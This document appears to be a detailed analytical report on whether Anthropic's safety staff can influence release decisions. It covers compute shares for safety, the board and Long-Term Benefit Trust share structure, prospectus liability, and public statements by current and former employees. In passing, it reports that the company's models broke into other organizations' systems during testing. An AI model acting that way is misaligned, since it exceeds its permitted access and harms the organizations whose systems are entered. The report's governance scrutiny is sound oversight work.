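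In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and it released models afterwards. It can defend those releases because a low risk may still be acceptable. Mowshowitz expects more such flexibility. He predicts that if a model technically crosses a risk threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will modify the threshold. An outsider could not tell a sensible correction from a retreat under commercial pressure unless the staff who set the threshold said publicly what they thought of the change.

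Anthropic has sometimes acted before a public failure. The February rollback, the April freeze and the security effort all came before it disclosed any incident. But each followed warning signs that its staff had already seen, and the broadest halt to testing came only after a competitor's disclosure prompted the company to look. There is no known case of a member of Anthropic's safety staff stopping a specific launch that the executives had approved.

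### Headcount, money and computing power

A team can influence decisions like these more easily if it has enough people and computing power to find problems. The few public figures on Anthropic's safety resources all come from the company.

| Resource | Public figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 5,300 at the end of September 2026 | Anthropic, in the prospectus |
| Safety staff, and their share of the total | No published figure found | Nobody |
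| Safety's share of computing power for AI research and development | About 6% in the week of 13–20 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Safety's share of computing power for AI-driven research and development | About 12% in the same week | Anthropic |
| Spending on safety research | None in the draft prospectus | Nobody |

The most basic gap is the missing headcount. Anthropic could publish the total number of people in its alignment, interpretability, red-teaming and safeguards groups each year. It would also need to explain how it counted them. In spring, 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and including them could make the safety workforce look much bigger for one quarter.

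Anthropic released the computing shares in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figures in the table. The safety total included work on alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The 12% figure covers only research work driven by AI agents. Safety projects appear to receive a larger share of that work than of all research computing, perhaps because huge training runs take up so much of the latter.

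It is hard to say what the right figure would be, though six per cent sounds small. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic called its estimates conservative and pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, a researcher who spends a month finding a flaw in a safety argument may use almost no computing power.

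The percentage also leaves out the computing power the company uses to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a developer that uses 64% of its total computing power to improve capabilities and 4% for other research. That 4% is about 6% of the developer's research computing, so the share for the same work looks about 50% larger when the company counts only research computing.

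Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. If all of that had gone to research and the July week had been typical, safety's 6% would have been about $540 million. The true amount must be lower, perhaps much lower, because some of the money went to serving customers.

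One week's figure cannot show a trend, and this week ended three days before the company began the review that led to its pauses. Safety's share of research computing power could also rise without any extra safety work. If a company used 6 units for safety and 94 for other research, then halved the other research, safety's share would rise from 6% to about 11%. A useful series of figures would give absolute amounts as well as percentages.

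Deciding what to count is also difficult. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to avoid a limit. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. A company that wants to look careful has the opposite incentive. Evaluations are hard to classify because a test of how well a model writes software can both warn of danger and help sell the product.

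In the draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic told investors that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did not explain who decides how to divide these resources. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose their computing use and that an independent auditor verify it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, but it reported the July percentages itself.

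## The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the prospectus

Anthropic's board is the only body inside the company that could overrule the chief executive in favor of safety staff. When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023, it explained that a board selects and oversees a company's leaders, who hire and manage the employees. The board therefore oversees safety staff only indirectly. Whether the board can help them depends on who picks the directors and what the directors hear from people lower in the company.

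### Five classes of share

Anthropic had to describe its top-level governance in some detail before it could sell shares to the public. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus. The detail that Google and Amazon hold Class N shares comes from thezvi.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
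| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

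The Class F share is a single share whose voting weight adjusts to keep the founders' proportion of the vote the same when the company issues more Class A stock. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every holder of Class A stock voted against them.

The founders decide together how to cast this vote. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an article on the final prospectus, each of the seven has one vote and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. If they cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A voters. Four founders can therefore outvote Dario Amodei on a stockholder matter.

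Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, names the seven, including Jared Kaplan. If he is still the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), he has a seventh of the vote that elects some of the directors who oversee him. That makes him hard to push aside when he objects to something, but also hard to discipline if he approves something he shouldn't.

Class E shares give safety staff their only special vote as employees, but that vote has little to do with safety work. According to thezvi, the number of shares an employee receives depends almost entirely on how much stock that person has pledged to charity. A salesman who has pledged a lot of stock could have more votes than the head of the Frontier Red Team.

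### Who fills the seven seats

Press reports usually credit the Trust with four of the board's seven seats. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, gives this figure and calls the Trust opaque.

The arrangement is less favourable to the trustees than that number suggests. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors outright, and the other stockholders, among whom the founders have the majority, elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Daniela Amodei as a member.

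HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories and would be a weak source alone. But thezvi also found in the prospectus that one of the Trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest. On the prospectus's cover, Anthropic claims only that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors.

The seventh director could decide a serious dispute. Suppose the head of alignment thinks a new model is dangerous and the three directors whom the Trust elects outright agree, but Dario Amodei and the other two stockholder-elected directors vote to release it. The seventh director would then break the tie. The founders and the Trust must both agree to that director's appointment, so he or she should be someone both sides trusted at the time. The trustees cannot remove the director on their own if they dislike the result.

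The trustees can therefore rely on choosing three directors, one fewer than a majority. This matters most if they want to dismiss the chief executive. The Trust cannot do that directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to work through the directors.

Before the listing, the Trust had a simpler right to four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post of 7 October, lists three directors whom the Trust had apparently elected, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break ties, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

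With three directors on each side, Dario Amodei would have won any vote that divided along those lines, so for at least four months the Trust's directors could not outvote the others. In that time Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, and published the August Risk Report. Nothing suggests that the board divided this way, and the trustees may just have been slow to find a suitable replacement. But if they had been anxious to keep their majority ready for an emergency, they would probably have hurried to fill the seat.

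### How the Trust can be overruled

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if large enough supermajorities agreed. It called these provisions a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. It said the required majorities would grow as the Trust gained power, but did not say how large they were.

Critics replied that nobody could assess the arrangement without the numbers. Some feared that a few profit-minded investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, together held enough stock to reach the threshold. Others pointed to a provision that let certain long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement, but they could only guess what it allowed.

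Three years later, Anthropic had still not published the main document, the trust agreement. On 7 October 2026, loops reported that the certificate of incorporation gave stockholders no way to override the trustees, and that it allowed the Trust's stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic also had an unpublished voting agreement, which could conceivably have required the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. loops hoped that the share sale would make both documents public.

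The prospectus at least made clearer who could overrule the Trust. thezvi concluded from it that the founders can if the employees join them. The critics were right that someone could overrule the trustees, but they were probably wrong to worry about Amazon and Google, whose stock does not vote on general matters.

Anthropic gives no threshold for such a vote on the cover of the prospectus, where it refers readers to later sections on governance and capital stock. The threshold would matter greatly to safety staff. If the founders needed only half the employee votes, they could probably get them in most disputes, because employees who chose to work for the founders are likely to trust them. If they needed nine-tenths, a determined minority could protect the trustees, and a few dozen researchers with large charitable pledges might be enough. The employee vote would then give safety staff formal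 authority, though only over the Trust's future and not over any model.

The founders' special vote can end. Libnanews reports that a transition begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The employees' Class E shares expire at the same time, according to thezvi, while the Trust keeps its right to appoint directors if its own share is still in place. The trustees would then be much more powerful, but that would not help a safety researcher who disagrees with the founders while they are still there.

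The structure does much more to protect Anthropic's leaders from impatient investors than to protect staff from those leaders. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft of the filing, in which Anthropic defends the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Ordinary stockholders might well have pushed for faster releases, so safety staff may be better off with the founders in control, but they still depend on the founders' judgement.

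### The trustees and what they receive

Anthropic intends the Trust to have five members with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The board chose the first five in 2023:

- Jason Matheny, head of the policy research organization RAND
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative
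- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

Shah chaired the Trust then and still does, according to KSL. A newer member, Chris Stubbs, works in a different field. Kahn (2026) reported the appointment on 21 October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the 2023 list does not reliably show who holds the other three seats.

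Neither Shah nor Stubbs built his career in AI safety, which fits thezvi's impression that the Trust is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". An astrophysicist can follow a statistical argument about test results, but a trustee who has never evaluated a language model may struggle to tell whether management has answered a researcher's objection or avoided it.

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) entitles the trustees to receive approved Risk Reports, comment on policy changes, request external reviews and approve the reviewers. They also reportedly get regular safety briefings. loops found that the certificate of incorporation required the company to notify the Trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

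Popular AI reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy and leaves them to work through advice and the choice of directors. Bilanz's statement that the Trust can stop company decisions is therefore easy to misread. The clearest exception to these limits is the trustees' right under the RSP to refuse a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. If the board deleted that rule over their objections, they could replace the directors they control, but those are probably three out of seven, and the rule would already be gone.

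The trustees' power to request a review may be their most useful right for safety staff. If a researcher's comment on a Risk Report worried the trustees, they could ask an outside body to investigate. But they would normally see the comment only after the report was approved, and only if it reached them in a recognizable form. The RSP's formal channel for reporting violations does not require that any trustee receive the reports.

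A report by the trustees would be excellent evidence of how much authority safety staff have. The trustees could disclose how often they had met safety staff without executives present, or whether they had ever asked for a review. But the Trust has no duty to make public filings. loops' description of the Trust mentions no such report, though this is weak evidence that none exists.

The Risk Reports sent to the Trust contain the company's conclusions, and sending them shows only that the five trustees had the chance to read them.

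### The safety and risk committee

The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members include Vas Narasimhan, who has led the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. The Trust, rather than the founders' votes, appears to have put both on the board. Both are used to large organizations in which bad news gets softened before it reaches the top. Like the trustees, neither is a specialist in AI safety.

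No charter for the committee could be found, nor any statement about whether safety staff report to it directly. Its name shows only that a channel exists. To judge whether the committee gives safety staff authority, an outsider would need to know whether the head of alignment can put an item on its agenda, whether it meets researchers without the chief executive present, and whether it can delay a release or only advise the full board. It would also help to know whether the company needs the committee's agreement to dismiss a senior member of safety staff, because that requirement would remove the easiest way to silence one.

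US rules already provide something similar for accountants. The audit committee of a listed company must consist of independent directors. It hires and oversees the outside auditor, has the right to pay for its own advisers, and must set up a confidential way for employees to complain about questionable accounting. These rules therefore give an accountant at Anthropic who suspects that someone has inflated the revenue a route to directors who don't work for the chief executive, but they leave the company to decide what route to offer a researcher who suspects that someone has played down a test result.

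Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Unlike most listed companies, it therefore does not need a majority of independent directors or an independent nominating committee. This exemption allows Daniela Amodei, an insider, to sit on the committee that must consent to the seventh director.

### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

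According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts stockholders in the near term. The draft described by The Straits Times was broader, saying that the company's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

The company also warns of the opposite danger, that it could sacrifice too little for safety. Competitive pressure, the departure of senior people or very rapid growth could pull it away from its mission and damage its culture, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of the filing. Together, the two warnings cover both outcomes.

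The business plan in Anthropic's prospectus shows some of the pressure on safety staff. thezvi reads the core of the plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. He also found that the company wants the whole industry to slow down frontier AI development but will not do so on its own. A safety researcher who asked for a long pause in automated research would therefore be asking Anthropic to stop work that it has told investors it needs.

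The company's fixed costs make such a request harder to grant. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts Anthropic's total contractual obligations at $895.4 billion, citing an amendment filed on 2 November. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Anthropic expects its revenue to rise far above that rate, and needs it to, because many of the contracts require payment whether or not it uses the computing power. The company could still afford to delay a model by a month, but it might not be able to afford a year without new models, and directors who know this may be less willing to hear that such a long pause is necessary.

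Public benefit status allows directors to accept such losses but does little to make them do so. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the legal form does not make directors accountable to the general public, and gave this as a reason for creating the Trust. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance profit against the public purpose, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety researcher with enough stock could sue, but only as a stockholder. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor cited by HeadTopics, doubts that even the Trust can hold the company to account on AI safety beyond a certain point.

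### Why liability helps with facts and not with warnings

A factual statement in a prospectus deserves more trust than the same statement on a company's website. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a false statement of material fact, or omits a fact needed to stop it from being misleading. Anthropic could be liable even if it took reasonable care and did not mean to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care, so each director had a personal reason to ask for proof before signing.

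Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also read the drafts. Anthropic submitted the first one confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing in October. The National Law Review explains that SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about a risk during such a review. Their questions discourage unsupported claims somewhat, but the SEC does not vouch for the prospectus, and Anthropic has to state on the cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

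Changes between the successive drafts may also be useful evidence. The National Law Review compares the drafts to find changes that the SEC may have prompted, mostly in financial matters, and somebody could do the same for safety. If Anthropic had claimed in June that its safety teams must approve every release, and had dropped the claim by October, a reader might suspect that its lawyers could not support it. The comparison would need care, because companies also revise drafts for their own reasons. Rijo noted that the November amendment added text on AI safety, and this late addition could have come from an SEC question, a new event or second thoughts.

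Liability is a limited check on claims about staff. A fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and few investors would care that the red team had asked for two more weeks of testing. Damages depend on a fall in the share price, so the company would owe very little for a false sentence that never affects the price. Anthropic can also lawfully leave out an objection it overruled, unless the omission makes something else in the document misleading.

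Risk warnings are much weaker evidence than statements of fact. A company protects itself by listing everything that might go wrong, and it loses almost nothing by including an unnecessary warning. The sentence about delaying or abandoning opportunities would be true even if Anthropic delayed only one minor product in ten years. A company whose safety staff had no power could print the same sentence, so its likelihood ratio, in the terms of the worked example at the start, is close to 1.

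A partial exception is that US courts have let investors sue companies for warning that something might happen when it already had. Companies therefore have a reason to mention past events alongside their warnings, and those passages are the ones worth reading closely.

| Statement to investors | Kind of statement | What it establishes about safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delayed pretraining a model by more than a month to protect it from theft | Past event | The delay happened; not who asked for it |
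| Anthropic has met its threshold for automated AI research | Formal determination | The company reached it; not who made it or who disagreed |
| Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and people | Description of a current risk | Staff have rivals for resources; not who decides between them |
| The public benefit purpose could delay or end opportunities | Warning | Almost nothing |
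| Safety and capability are "mutually reinforcing" in the company's culture | Promotion | Almost nothing |

Lawyers who fear a lawsuit tend to cut strong claims about safety before modest ones. Even if safety staff had a veto, a cautious lawyer might leave it out of the prospectus, because the first release that went ahead over an objection would make the claim look false. A prospectus that doesn't mention a veto is therefore only mild evidence that none exists.

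### Filings after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 on the terms in the final prospectus. Its next full disclosure should be its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027. Investors who sue over a false statement in later reports generally have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. A claim in the prospectus about safety staff is therefore slightly better evidence than the same claim in a later report.

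Listed companies must also announce some events within four business days, including the departure of a director, the chief executive or one of the best-paid executives. The public would therefore soon know if the Trust removed a director. But if the nominating committee refused the Trust's choice for the seventh seat, the seat might stay empty, as it did last summer. Anthropic would have to announce the RSO's resignation only if the RSO also held one of the executive positions the rule covers, and it probably would not have to announce the resignation of the head of alignment.

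## Statements by current and former employees

Outsiders usually learn why a safety researcher left Anthropic only if that person explains it. Company documents contain no first-hand account of safety staff objecting to a release and what executives then did, but employees could provide one. Several people wrote publicly about safety at Anthropic in 2026, while working there or soon after leaving. None of the best-known statements includes such an account, though a few of the writers described the pressures on staff.

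### What each speaker could see

Someone who reviewed a model before its release can report whether the executives listened, but a researcher elsewhere in the company would usually know of a disputed release only from gossip. The table sorts six people by what they could probably see in their jobs.

| Speaker | Work at Anthropic | What the job probably let them see |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment science; co-wrote the Stress-Testing team's review in 2025 | Safety advice on some models, and the response to it |
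| Holden Karnofsky | Led work on the 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | The internal argument over the policy |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led the Safeguards Research Team until February 2026 | How the company received his team's work |
| Samuel Marks | Leads the Cognitive Oversight team | Research priorities in his own area |
| Shaya Zarkesh | Led a research infrastructure team until about August 2026 | The demands of research teams; the general atmosphere |
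| Jacob Coxon | Trained models for four months, until September 2026 | The general atmosphere |

Hubinger was in the best position to know how executives treat safety advice, but his widely reported remarks were about the state of alignment research. Coxon reached by far the largest audience but was among those with the least opportunity to see how executives treat that advice.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

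Sharma left on 9 February 2026 and published his farewell letter to colleagues in a blog post, *Why I Left Anthropic*. Landymore writes in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma had led the Safeguards Research Team since it began in early 2025.

Newspapers mostly quoted Sharma's line that "the world is in peril", by which he meant AI, bioweapons and a series of other crises. In a passage more relevant to the authority of safety staff, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He ran a safety team and had been there for about two years, so he was well placed to know that such pressures existed. But he didn't identify who applied them or what, if anything, had been set aside, so the passage doesn't show whether staff ever gave in to them.

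Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma explained part of the reason in a footnote. He had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents that he would have liked to share, but confidentiality agreements prevented it. So the lack of detail is weak evidence that he had none to give. The title of one document, *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*, suggests that he was proposing some change to how the company worked, and he wrote elsewhere in the letter that he was proud of his recent work on internal transparency mechanisms. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic adopted everything he asked for or only the easy parts.

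The letter also contains some evidence in the company's favour. Sharma had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and wrote that he had been able to put them into production. He also praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions. A safety team that gets its work into the product has some influence over how the product behaves, though less power than if it could delay the product. But even an honest insider can miss a great deal. When Sharma left, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had been off on its human feedback platforms for about nine months, and he gave no sign of knowing this.

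His last day came 15 days before Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Staff had been discussing the change for some time, and he may have left because of it. He did not mention the change, but his confidentiality agreements might have stopped him from doing so.

Some press accounts overstated Mrinank Sharma's role. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* exaggerated his position in the headline but gave his actual post in the article. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* described his team as the group responsible for keeping AI models safe. His researchers worked alongside the main Safeguards group, and he had no known authority to approve a release. The headline also said he had warned of declining values, although he had described difficulties that lasted throughout his time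 at the company. Global News listed sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users, among the crises that led him to leave, but he had mentioned it as a subject he was glad to have studied.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining research, mostly at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) reported that he had moved to safety research a week before he resigned, while Deutscher's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) placed him on the pretraining team until he left. Either way, he had very little time to see how Anthropic treats the advice of its safety staff.

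His argument was longer than the phrase "gambling with our lives", which most headlines used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quoted much of it, and Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gave the thread at length in Turkish. He made five main claims:

- People who build AI sincerely believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many executives who choose their words carefully in the press admit their fears in private.
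- Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly, because both are racing towards AI that can improve itself.
- Anthropic's staff understand the danger well, but they think they must get there first because nobody else will be responsible.
- A private company should not take such a gamble on everyone's behalf.
- American AI companies could agree to slow down, and preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

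None of these claims is about safety advice being overruled. Coxon drew on inside knowledge only in his remarks about what people at the two companies believe and admit in private. An outsider could reach his other judgements from public information. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had little reason to invent the admission that he had seen no such compromise, because it weakened his case against his former employer. However, he would not have seen every compromise during his four months in pretraining.

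Axios called Coxon a "whistleblower" in its headline, which normally means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but Gizmodo noted that he acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) more accurately described him as one of the researchers helping to build frontier AI. His posts had more than 115 million views within about a day, but their reach is not evidence about Anthropic. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

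The company's reply did not address who decides either. A spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the RSP, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an earlier promise from the company to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Neither statement gives an example of a safety researcher successfully slowing something down.

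### A serving manager agrees in public

Evan Hubinger replied to Coxon's posts on X within a day and agreed with him. He wrote that people at the company really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the reply in full and called Hubinger a "serving executive". Fortune (2026) called him the company's "current head of alignment".

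Both descriptions probably overstate Hubinger's role. He leads alignment science, a research group. Observer had named Jan Leike as the leader of the alignment work ten months earlier, and Hubinger is not known to be one of the executives who approve releases. He is still a manager who was well placed to know what he was talking about.

The 10% estimate reveals little about Anthropic. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or at 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful. He made it under his own name when Anthropic was weeks away from publishing its prospectus, a stage at which most companies would prefer their managers not to announce that a central problem has no solution in sight. The remark is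 strong evidence that Anthropic does not forbid its safety staff to publish alarming views.

It is easier for a company to let employees voice alarm about AI risk than to let them oppose its decisions. Anthropic has itself warned of catastrophic risk for years, and its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Hubinger repeated a view that the founders largely share, and he defended the company's effort in the same post. He didn't name a model that the company should have held back or a colleague who had made a bad decision. His reply therefore doesn't confirm that staff can dissent safely.

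Samuel Marks also responded to Coxon, in a thread that he said was not on Anthropic's behalf. He wrote that developers keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. He also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

If Marks is right, safety staff have a problem that no reporting channel would fix. They usually influence decisions through information, since a researcher who proves that a model is dangerous can change the mind of an executive who thought it was safe. But an executive who already accepts that the technology might kill everyone, and who continues because they believe a rival would be worse, will not necessarily stop when shown more evidence of danger. The researcher would also have to argue about the rivals, and safety staff have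 no special knowledge of them.

### Insiders on particular decisions

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, wrote in a forum post defending version 3.0 of the RSP that he had pushed for the change for about a year and had led the work on the new policy. He believed that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts, and he accepted significant responsibility for the move away from hard commitments.

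This is good evidence for the fourth claim, that safety staff have changed decisions, if Karnofsky counts as safety staff. He probably does, since his work on the policy is about reducing risk. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported the result as the removal of a core safety commitment. The commercial side of the company is unlikely to resist an employee who asks for fewer binding rules, so we can infer little from his success about what would happen to someone who asked for more. Karnofsky is also married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. His arguments may have won on their merits, but an ordinary researcher with the same arguments might have had more trouble getting a hearing.

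No named member of the safety staff has publicly described arguing against the rewrite while the company was considering it. Perhaps nobody did, but the change upset many people outside the company, so it probably upset some employees too.

The most detailed criticism from a former employee is *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November, a week after the listing. Zarkesh describes joining in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research, later leading an internal infrastructure team, and leaving about three months before the letter. In Zarkesh's experience, the bar for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind seemed very high. Zarkesh links this to many employees' sincere belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, which gives them an altruistic reason to keep it ahead and makes compromises on safety easier to justify.

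Zarkesh named two policies that had given way to competition: the commitment to pause, and a decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's conversations. The company later reversed that decision. Keeping the conversations would presumably have made misuse easier to find afterwards, so on Zarkesh's account Anthropic put customers' wishes ahead of a safety measure. This example is the closest any of the six speakers came to naming a decision in which commercial pressure overrode a precaution. But Zarkesh didn't claim to have been involved, and supported both examples with links to public articles. It isn't clear from the letter whether safety staff had asked the company to drop the arrangement or whether they objected to the reversal.

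Zarkesh also credited Anthropic for embedding outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Praise from a critic deserves some weight, but the company announced the evaluators and the delay after Zarkesh had left. On those two, the letter adds a former insider's opinion but no new testimony.

Anonymous sources have added only a general impression. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three former employees and two other people familiar with the company described it as struggling at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The reporter knows who these sources are and can judge what they were able to see, but her readers can't tell whether a former employee worked on the red team or in recruiting. The article also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,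 who said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler did not work at Anthropic, so his remark is evidence about its reputation among researchers.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan's September article mentions senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among them but does not give totals by employer, and no count of the Anthropic signatories could be found. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been about a quarter of its workforce.

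The signatures show that a good number of people in the industry wanted a way to slow down and were willing to ask for one under their own names. They don't show that the signatories were safety staff, or that anyone at Anthropic had asked for a particular project to stop and been refused. Signing was also fairly safe, because the request was addressed to the whole industry and didn't blame any particular employer.

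The letter may have had some effect. Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to growing concerns like these, but she gave no source for the connection, and the break-ins during testing would have been reason enough to pause. Amodei himself called for pacing about two months after the letter. He may have listened to his employees, or they may have felt able to sign because they knew he agreed with them.

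### Non-disparagement agreements

Employers who pay severance often ask for a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize the company. Such agreements became a scandal in AI in May 2024, when reporters found that OpenAI had threatened to take back the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign one. Anthropic's agreements became public shortly afterwards.

In an online discussion in July 2024, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that the company had put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements by default, and into some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested shares. He said that Anthropic had started to remove the terms on 1 June, a few weeks after the reports about OpenAI, because it had concluded that they conflicted with its mission. McCandlish promised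 not to enforce old agreements against anyone who wanted to raise concerns about safety, and said that people who had signed were free to disclose it.

He also conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Critics went further and described the clauses as concealed. To outsiders, a former employee who can't reveal such a clause looks the same as one who has no complaints, so the silence of people who left with severance before the middle of 2024 is very weak evidence that they had none.

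Anthropic added the promise to the RSP in October 2024. Any non-disparagement clause it offered would have to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. Version 3.4 keeps the protection for safety concerns. This is an improvement, though how much it protects depends on what counts as a safety concern. A complaint that an executive misled staff about a test result surely qualifies, but a complaint that the executive is untrustworthy might not.

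The rule also leaves ordinary confidentiality duties in place, and these stopped Sharma. A former employee can write that Anthropic is reckless, but may be unable to write that the red team asked for two more weeks on a certain model and that a certain executive refused. Outsiders therefore hear more opinions than facts they could check. The law protects some disclosures to regulators, but those need not become public.

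### Shares, loyalty and silence

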